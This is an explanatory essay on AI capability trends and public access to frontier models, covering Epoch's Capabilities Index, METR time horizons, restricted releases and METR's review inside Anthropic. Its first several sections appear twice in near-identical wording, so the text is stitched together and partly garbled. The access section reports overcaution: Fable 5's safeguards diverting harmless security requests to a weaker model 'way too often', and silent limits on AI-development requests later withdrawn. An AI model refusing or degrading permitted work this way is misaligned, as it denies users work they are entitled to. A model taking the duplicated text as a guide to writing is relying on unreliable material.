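# Whether AI models will keep improving, and who will be able to use the better ones

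## The two forecasts: better models, and models you can use

People often call today's artificial intelligence "the worst AI you will ever use." They mean that a firm designing a product, or a teacher designing a course, should plan for next year's AI to do more than this year's, and should not build around weaknesses that will soon disappear. They are mostly talking about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, answer questions, program computers and carry out long tasks. The best-known products are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

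Ethan Mollick, a professor of innovation at the Wharton School, put the saying in a 2024 book and called it a conclusion "hard for a lot of us to grasp", according to the extracts in Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence*. It became the last of his four rules for working with AI, which he explained that June on a Stanford Seed podcast (2024). People who sell the models have said similar things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Stanford audience that GPT-4, then the company's best model, was "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again", according to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024). About a year later, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, turned the idea into a design rule. In Lenny's Newsletter, *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* summarises the rule as "model maximalism",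 which means building for abilities that are only just emerging and not spending much effort working around today's limits.

The saying contains two claims. The first, that better models will exist, is about technology. The second, implied by the words "you will use", is about what companies and governments will do with those models. Altman gave a reason for the second. He explained that OpenAI released its models early and often because building a very advanced system "in a basement" would leave the world unprepared, though he added that events could change the policy. Mollick relied on what he observed in 2024. He liked to tell audiences at Goldman Sachs that the AI open to "every kid in Mozambique" beat what the bank was using internally, because "companies do not have secretly better models." That was a fair description of how the industry sold its products at the time, but nothing in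 the technology guarantees it. Two years later Mollick was reviewing Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model whose less restricted form, Mythos 5, Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

### Level, pace and change of pace

Suppose a test measures the best model each year, and the scores are 100, 110, 115 and 117. These scores are the level of capability, meaning what a model can do when somebody uses it well. The pace is the rise per year, which is 10, then 5, then 2. The change of pace is minus 5, then minus 3. Progress slows every year, but the last model is still the best so far. If each later gain were half the one before, the scores would keep rising towards 119 without reaching it.

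"AI progress is slowing" and "this is the worst AI you will ever use" can both be true, and people who quote one against the other are often talking about different things. How much progress people notice also depends on what they use the models for. The Obsolete Newsletter, whose author had predicted in mid-2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, withdrew the prediction around the turn of 2025. By then models had made large gains in programming and in graduate-level science questions, which most people never ask a chatbot. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher on such tests, yet the next day several major newspapers still carried headlines suggesting a slowdown.

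AI models may keep improving even under a fairly pessimistic forecast. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, written a week before he joined Anthropic, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) describes two futures that would not surprise him. In one, models outdo human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. In the other, the technology plateaus, but models still get better and cheaper in "normal" ways. Someone who only wants their tools not to get worse needn't worry about which future arrives, but the difference matters to someone delaying a project until models improve, because small yearly gains may not be worth the wait.

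### How a model is made, and how it reaches people

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A program combines these numbers with the text it receives to calculate which fragment of text is likely to come next. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly take passages from a huge collection of text, have the model predict each next fragment, and adjust the numbers to make the right prediction a little more likely. A later stage of training depends on whether the model's answers are correct. According to Carlini, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and reinforcing whatever it had done when it got the right answer. All of this takes compute, the calculation used to train a model, run it or experiment on it. Carlini puts the cost of the most expensive training run of 2019 at a few tens of thousands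 of dollars, and that of the largest runs five years later at a few tens of millions.

Training produces a file that most people never handle. The developer keeps it in a data centre and serves it, which means that customers send requests over the internet and the developer's machines send back answers. The requests come through an app or an API, which Tulane University's *AI's Widening Digital Divide* describes as "a pipe that lets one piece of software talk to another". Every answer uses compute, so companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. In a late-2026 OpenAI price list, GPT-6 Pro costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 costs a fifth as much. At those rates, submitting a long book of 200,000 tokens and getting back 20,000 tokens of commentary costs $3 with GPT-6 Pro and 60 cents with GPT-6.

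A company that serves a model to customers controls what runs, and it can use one product name for several models. In August 2025 Mollick complained that a question to "GPT-5" sometimes went to the best AI available and sometimes to one of the worst, and that the product might switch between them within a single conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A developer can serve a finished model to everyone, but it has other options. In a restricted release, it serves the model only to users whom it, or a government, has approved. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 was open to all, while Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences. In internal deployment, the developer keeps the model for its own staff. It can also publish the file itself, making an open-weight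 model that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The developer then has no practical way of taking it back. In November 2026, Willison had Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open-weight model, running on a laptop. Its 27 billion parameters (the "27B") fill 27 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Why the level rarely falls

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. The level of the technology is therefore that of the best model anyone has built and kept, so a disappointing new model doesn't lower it. Carlini's example was GPT-4.5, which cost OpenAI far more than GPT-4 and which he judged only slightly better on nearly every benchmark. That was a bad sign for the pace of progress in early 2025.

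Methods last too, though less securely. Researchers publish many of them, and the ones that companies keep secret survive in internal documents and employees' memories. Companies now keep much of this secret. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic did not disclose its new models' parameter count, architecture, training data or methods. If a company like that collapsed, outsiders might have to rediscover part of what it knew, but they would probably succeed. Within three months of Fable 5's release, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which Willison (2026) called its obvious competitor.

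Still, abilities do lapse. Twelve men walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972, and Carlini pointed out in 2025 that nobody had done so since. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years, then halved within five more and never recovered. Someone extending the curve in the 1960s would have expected bases on the moon. I take this more as a warning that AI progress could slow than that existing abilities could be lost, because every landing needed a new rocket and new money, whereas a stored model needs only chips and electricity to run again.

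## The two forecasts: better models, and models you can use

People often call today's artificial intelligence "the worst AI you will ever use." They offer this as planning advice, meaning that a firm designing a product, or a teacher designing a course, should expect next year's AI to do more than this year's and should not build around weaknesses that will soon disappear. By AI they mostly mean large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, program computers and carry out long tasks. The best-known products built on them are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

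Ethan Mollick, a professor of innovation at the Wharton School, put the saying in a 2024 book and called it a conclusion "hard for a lot of us to grasp", according to the extracts in Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence*. It became the last of his four rules for working with AI, which he explained that June on a podcast from Stanford Seed (2024). People who sell the models have their own versions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again" in a talk transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024). About a year later Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, turned the idea into a design rule. Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* summarises it as "model maximalism", which means building for abilities that are only just emerging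 and not spending much effort working around today's limits.

The saying contains two claims. The first, that better models will exist, is about technology. The second, implied by the words "you will use", is about what companies and governments will do with those models. Altman's reason for the second was that OpenAI released its models early and often, because building a very advanced system "in a basement" would leave the world unprepared, though he added that events could change the policy. Mollick's reason was an observation about 2024. He liked to tell audiences at Goldman Sachs that the AI open to "every kid in Mozambique" beat what the bank was using internally, because "companies do not have secretly better models." That was a fair description of how the industry sold its products at the time, but nothing in the technology guarantees it. Two years later, in One Useful Thing's *What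 it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick was reviewing Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model. Anthropic gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to selected partners.

### Level, pace and change of pace

Suppose a test measures the best model in existence once a year, and the scores are 100, 110, 115 and 117. These scores are the level of capability, meaning what a model can do when somebody uses it well. The pace is the rise per year, which is 10, then 5, then 2. The change of pace is minus 5, then minus 3. Progress slows every year, but the last model is still the best so far. If each later gain were half the one before, the scores would keep rising towards 119 without reaching it.

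"AI progress is slowing" and "this is the worst AI you will ever use" can both be true, and people who quote one against the other are often talking about different things. How much progress people notice also depends on what they use AI for. The Obsolete Newsletter, whose author had predicted in mid-2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, retracted the prediction around the turn of 2025. By then models had improved greatly at programming and at graduate-level science questions, which most people never ask a chatbot. The day after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with large gains on such tests, several major news outlets still ran headlines suggesting a slowdown.

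Models can keep improving even under a fairly gloomy forecast. Nicholas Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), written a week before he joined Anthropic, describes two futures that would not surprise him. In one, models do most economically useful mental work better than human experts within three to five years. In the other, the technology reaches a plateau, but models still get better and cheaper in "normal" ways. The difference matters little to someone who only wants their tools not to get worse, but it matters to someone putting off a project until models improve, because small yearly gains may not be worth the wait.

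### How a model is made, and how it reaches people

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A program combines these numbers with the text it receives and calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly have the model predict the next fragment in passages from a huge collection of text, then adjust the numbers slightly to make the right prediction more likely. A later stage of training uses the results of the model's attempts to solve problems. Carlini says the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by giving an earlier model hard problems and reinforcing whatever it had done when it reached the right answer. All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, running it or experimenting on it. Carlini puts the most expensive training run of 2019 at a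 few tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest runs five years later at a few tens of millions.

Training a model produces a file that most people never handle. The developer keeps it on machines in a data centre and serves it, which means that customers send requests over the internet and the machines send back answers. The requests come through an app or through an API, which Tulane University's *AI's Widening Digital Divide* describes as "a pipe that lets one piece of software talk to another". Every answer uses compute, so companies often charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. On a late-2026 OpenAI price list, GPT-6 Pro costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 costs a fifth of that. At those rates, sending in a long book of 200,000 tokens and getting back 20,000 tokens of commentary costs $3 with GPT-6 Pro and 60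 cents with GPT-6.

When customers use a model through a company's service, the company decides which model actually runs. One product name can cover several models. In August 2025 Mollick, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), complained that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the product might switch between them within a single conversation.

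A developer can do several things with a finished model besides serving it to everyone. In a restricted release, it serves the model only to users whom it or a government has approved. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was open to all while Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences. A developer can also keep a model for its own staff, which is called internal deployment, or publish the model file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way of taking it back. In November 2026, Willison ran one such model, the Chinese Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop. The "27B" stands for 27 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 27 gigabytes, small enough to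 fit on a cheap memory stick.

### Why the level rarely falls

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. The level of the technology is therefore set by the best model anyone has built and kept. A disappointing new model doesn't lower that level, because the older models still exist. Carlini's example of a disappointment was GPT-4.5, which he judged only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. In early 2025, that looked like a bad sign for the pace of progress.

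Methods also last, though less securely. Researchers publish many of them, and those that companies keep secret survive in internal documents and staff's memories. Companies now keep a good deal secret. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a company like Anthropic collapsed, outsiders might have to rediscover part of what it knew, but they would probably succeed. Within three months of Fable 5's release, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra on the way to customers, and Willison (2026) considered it a direct competitor to Fable 5.

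Still, abilities are sometimes lost. Twelve men walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972, but as Carlini pointed out in 2025, nobody had done so in the five decades since. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years, and someone in the 1960s who extrapolated from that growth would have expected bases on the moon. Instead, the share halved within five more years and never recovered. This comparison is a better warning that AI progress could slow than that existing abilities could be lost. Every landing needed a new rocket and a great deal of new money, whereas a stored model needs only chips and electricity to run again.

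The level itself would fall only if something destroyed or locked away the best weights everywhere, or the machines that run them. A war that cut off the supply of chips might do this over some years, and so might an enforced law ordering developers to delete their strongest models. Improvement could stop for much lesser reasons, and Carlini's list includes a shortage of training data or compute, investors losing patience, and a hard limit in the present type of model. Governments or companies could also agree to stop. Carlini still believed that something would get in the way of exponential growth, but said he had "no earthly idea" what.

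### Four tests of access

The best model can't get worse while its file survives, but users can still lose access to it because they depend on what somebody else agrees to serve that day. Access means being able to use a model in practice, and it requires four things. Somebody must offer the model to people like the user. The law, and often an employer or a school, must permit its use. The user must be able to afford it. And the version the user gets must not have been made less capable at the task they need it for.

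OpenAI did not offer GPT-6 Astra to free ChatGPT users when it launched the model in September 2026. According to the announcement, as quoted by Willison, the model went first to "a limited set of organizations" and then to the paid plans and the API. Wide release is fairly new. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI sold GPT-3 through an API to people with the money and technical skill to use it, according to Tulane University's essay.

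People are routinely denied permission to use AI models, for example when a bank blocks chatbots on its office computers. They can also lose access suddenly. On 12 June 2026 a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to switch both off for every customer. Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 6:59 that evening the script logged an error message recommending the older Opus 4.8, so the AI he could use the next day was worse.

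Price is a familiar obstacle to using the best models. Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Mass Intelligence* that until about the summer of 2025, free users had only older and smaller models, and the best ones cost between $20 and $200 a month. Now the amount of use a customer can afford matters too, because newer models can work for hours on a task and the results often improve the longer they run. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Nine Things About Claude Mythos 5 That Matter* warns that models "can keep getting better for longer than you can keep solvent", and mentions a user who spent $1 million in a day on Fable 5. Two customers may therefore get quite different capability from the same model.

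The last test is the easiest to overlook, because a user can fail it while apparently using the new model. One Useful Thing found that Fable 5's safeguards trip "at the faintest hint of a security problem" and pass the request to a weaker model, which Mollick thinks happens "way too often". A shopkeeper who asks for help securing the shop's website may then be paying for one model and getting another. Users can see that switch, but in June 2026 Anthropic also announced silent limits on some requests about AI development. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and Willison noted that it withdrew them after an outcry from researchers. Quality can also drop by accident. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had traced a decline in Claude Code, its programming tool, to three separate engineering mistakes.

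### Forecasts that could turn out false

The popular form of the saying is nearly impossible to refute because it has no date or measure, and "you" could be anyone. Both forecasts need a date, a measure and a specific group of users.

One possible capability forecast is that by 31 December 2027, the research group Epoch AI will have published a higher score on its Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks, than any it had published by 31 December 2026. This tests only whether the top score rises. A forecaster who cares about pace could add a minimum increase, such as five points. Epoch can't score a model that only its developer may test, so a secret model could be better than all earlier ones without raising the published index.

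The access forecast can be made about Mollick's pupil in Mozambique. On 31 December 2027, a pupil there with a free account from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will be able to use, for schoolwork, a model that scores higher than the best one available on such an account a year earlier. That sentence includes all four tests. Changing the person or the purpose changes the forecast, so the answer might be different for a security engineer in Maputo.

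The second forecast can come true even if the first doesn't. If free accounts run models below the frontier, those models can improve for a while after the frontier stops advancing, because companies pass on what they already have. The frontier can also advance while the pupil's model stays the same. Both forecasts are weaker than Mollick's 2024 remark that the pupil had AI at least as good as the bank's. If the best model goes from 100 to 130 while the pupil's goes from 90 to 100, the pupil has better AI than before, but the gap has tripled. Someone worried about the gap should forecast the access lag, the time between a capability first existing anywhere and a given group being able to use it.

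Carlini asks people who believe in a fundamental limit on language models to say in advance what result would change their minds. He had set himself such a test around 2021, when it seemed obvious to him that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he changed his mind when models managed it. People who expect steady improvement can do the same. The pupil's forecast is easy to test this way, because it would be wrong if a free account offered nothing better on the last day of 2027 than it did a year before.

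## Measured trends in capability

A forecast that the best score will keep rising needs a test that is still useful years later, and most AI tests don't stay useful that long. Once models get nearly every question right, a better model can hardly score higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of WinoGrande, an older benchmark on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly, although o3 is the better model. On very hard benchmarks, weak models all score zero even when their abilities are quite different.

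### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that models tested on different ones can be compared. This is like comparing two pupils who sat different exams by looking at other pupils who sat both. If most of them did worse on the second exam, it was probably harder, and a good mark on it should count for more.

Ho and colleagues give every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D. They then predict each score with this formula:

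score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a percentage between 0 and 100, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one that is a unit better scores 73%, and one that is three units better scores 95%. A fourth unit adds only three percentage points, so a nearly solved test barely distinguishes between strong models. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 paper used 1,324 real scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in a steady rise in capability over time.

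The calculation determines only the relative distances between models, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A model that scores 165 is therefore three quarters as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is not "10% better" than GPT-5 in any useful sense, because that percentage depends on where the scale starts.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Lee reports a similar split at the top of the index in 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by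 167 to 164. A programmer who chose a model by its overall score would therefore have chosen the one that was weaker at software engineering.

### Fourteen points a year

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that had set a record when they were released. It separated reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, from models that don't. After OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, record scores rose by 14 points a year. Among models without reasoning, they rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, in February 2025.

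| Model | Release | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, which Epoch announced in its newsletter of 11 November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists these two at the top of the index. Epoch's September trend line, extended to the week of the announcement, reaches 168. Epoch expected the next record to fall between about 164 and 174 with 90% probability, so Fable 5.2 scored at the top of the expected range. Part of the gap between its score and the trend line may come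 from Epoch recalculating the index as new results arrive, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in the November newsletter.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the change of pace was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. However, several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear from these data whether the faster pace is steady or still increasing.

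The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not been training their models to work within such limits, though it also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so AI tools for other work, such as editing novels, may not have improved at the same rate.

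### A slower pace and a flat year

If the pace fell back to 6 points a year now, the best model would score 192 in three years, instead of the 216 it would reach at 14 points a year. That 24-point difference is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But 192 is still 18 points above today's best model, Fable 5.2. Even if progress slowed by more than half, the best models of late 2029 would be almost as far above Fable 5.2 as GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

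Progress on the index has nearly stopped once before. After GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, no model beat its score until Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, and then by only 0.3 points. The uncertainty on both scores is several points, so the frontier may have moved a little or not at all. Some users may have been given a weaker model during this period, because the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 121.9, about four points below the March version, though these intervals also overlap.

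The trend in that year's records was flat. Less than ten months later, o1 scored 142.7, a rise of 16 points. One flat year is therefore weak evidence that the technology has reached a limit, though a single episode isn't enough to estimate how often such pauses end in rapid progress.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures capability in human working time, which has an everyday meaning that points on the ECI lack. It collects software tasks and times skilled people on them. METR typically had about four human attempts at each task and averaged the times of the successful ones (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). It then has models try the same tasks repeatedly and works out how their chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human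 working time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a time horizon of about four minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of five hours and twenty minutes, with a margin of error from under three hours to over twelve. METR's measure ignores how long the AI takes, so the model might need only a few minutes for a five-hour task. It also fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is too often for many kinds of work.

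Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than horizons at 50%. In METR's original formula, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. If that factor were two and a model had even odds on four-hour tasks, its odds would be 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on one-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would then be one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After enlarging the set of tasks from 170 to 228, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in task length every year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early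 2026, had already calculated about the same pace and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet, though an average over several years would be slow to reveal one.

The two measures agree fairly well where both exist. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score closely predicts its time horizon. Converted into ECI points, their formula implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points, which takes about four months at 14 points a year and about nine months at 6 points a year. Even at the slower pace, the horizon would be sixteen times longer in three years if the relationship held that far. It may not, because they fitted it to much weaker models than today's.

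The November update also included longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models' judgment seems to be improving too, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to stay hard to establish because nobody can grade it automatically.

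### How solid is the time-horizon trend?

METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take humans, and those times are often guesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts made them 28% to 47% longer, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the ordinary differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

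An error that lengthens every horizon by the same proportion would not affect the measured pace, because the doubling time stays the same, but an error that grows with task length would. If METR found better engineers for its harder tasks, the engineers' times would be too short, and progress on long tasks would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

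Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on a chart of doublings. METR's estimates put the first GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at an hour, so a good part of the growth between them was in the range where difficulty hardly rises. The later growth is more impressive because it was in the range where longer tasks are steadily harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially.

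### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Published scores leave out unreleased models. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking at internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

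METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In METR's main measurement, which used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the speedup.

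When METR counted models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the first explanation is correct, part of the acceleration is not real.

Epoch's public table shows how much such comparisons can depend on one model's score. The frontier rose about 13 points a year from the first reasoning models to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and about 18 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. That is also an acceleration of 1.4 times. But GPT-5 Pro scored about two points below Epoch's trend line. If the calculation uses the line instead of that model's score, the pace is about 15 points a year in both periods and there is no acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating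 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. In his view, Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

Outsiders can't check this properly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so the assessment is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone. But readers still have to trust METR's reading of data that METR considered open to several interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models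 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

If METR is right, that supports the forecast that better models will exist but counts against the forecast that people will be able to use them, because the clearest evidence of faster progress comes from models that only Anthropic's staff had.

### Twelve minutes of real work

On 21 November, the writer Ramez Naam challenged these charts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI in their own employees' work. He compared time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. When he converted ECI scores into METR's units, he got horizons 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

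The gap was wider still against the best model on the index as of 1 September, which had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's models managed about 12 minutes of human work at that success rate, and Google's about 9. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

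OpenAI had reported the unevenness itself three days before Naam's essay. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) acknowledged that the company's models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check. OpenAI had sounded much more confident in September, when its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

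The estimates of a few days and 12 minutes can both be right. A model can complete some multi-day tasks when a researcher defines them well and directs the work, yet succeed on fewer than 80% of ordinary requests, many of which leave out something a colleague would know. Which figure matters depends on the user. A company with people who can write careful instructions and check the results will get more from the model than someone who wants to hand over a job without supervising it.

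One of the three objections Naam's essay answers is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. This has some force, because the 26.7 hours comes from a conversion, not a direct measurement. An error in the conversion could account for part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that it accounts for a factor of 33. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little data from Anthropic to test this, and criticises the company for not publishing more.

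The remaining objection is that real requests can include tasks nobody could complete as asked, which make a high success threshold much harder to reach. If one request in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, even a perfect model can't reach 80%. So the length of the company horizons depends partly on what employees ask for. The growth of those horizons may too. OpenAI's September post describes staff giving agents increasingly complex work, and a better model can seem barely improved if it gets harder requests.

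Even with these allowances, Naam is right that people who read METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do unsupervised in an office are expecting too much. Epoch's experience supports him. Hong tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But Naam's evidence is about how useful the models are and how quickly that is changing. It doesn't support the idea that improvement has stopped, because OpenAI's internal horizon still grew between June and October.

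### The limits of a trend line

METR has had trouble keeping its tests hard enough for new models. In the January 2026 version, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. That month, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought this was much too low, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model fails very few of a test's tasks, the test can't distinguish it from a much better one, so scores might level off even if models keep improving.

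No one has a scale on which equal steps are equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, contrasts AI scores with temperature, where one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, a claim that progress is "twice as fast" depends on the index as much as on the models. For example, the same time horizons form a steep curve when plotted in hours and a straight line when plotted in doublings. But stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which model ranks highest, so the forecast that next year's best model will beat this year's is more reliable than any forecast of how much better it will be.

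Benchmarks also test some abilities thoroughly and others hardly at all. A rising index is good evidence of progress in programming and mathematics, but weak evidence about whether a model can judge which research question is worth a year's work, and no evidence about untested skills.

The trend lines also don't show why they should continue. Ho and colleagues extended theirs to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks, but they called the forecast naive because it ignores whatever was driving the trend. In Epoch's data, extending the line for models without reasoning to November 2026 would have predicted a best score of about 146. The actual best score was 174 because companies had found a new way to train models, which no one could have predicted from the earlier scores.

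## What models of growth predict if inputs slow

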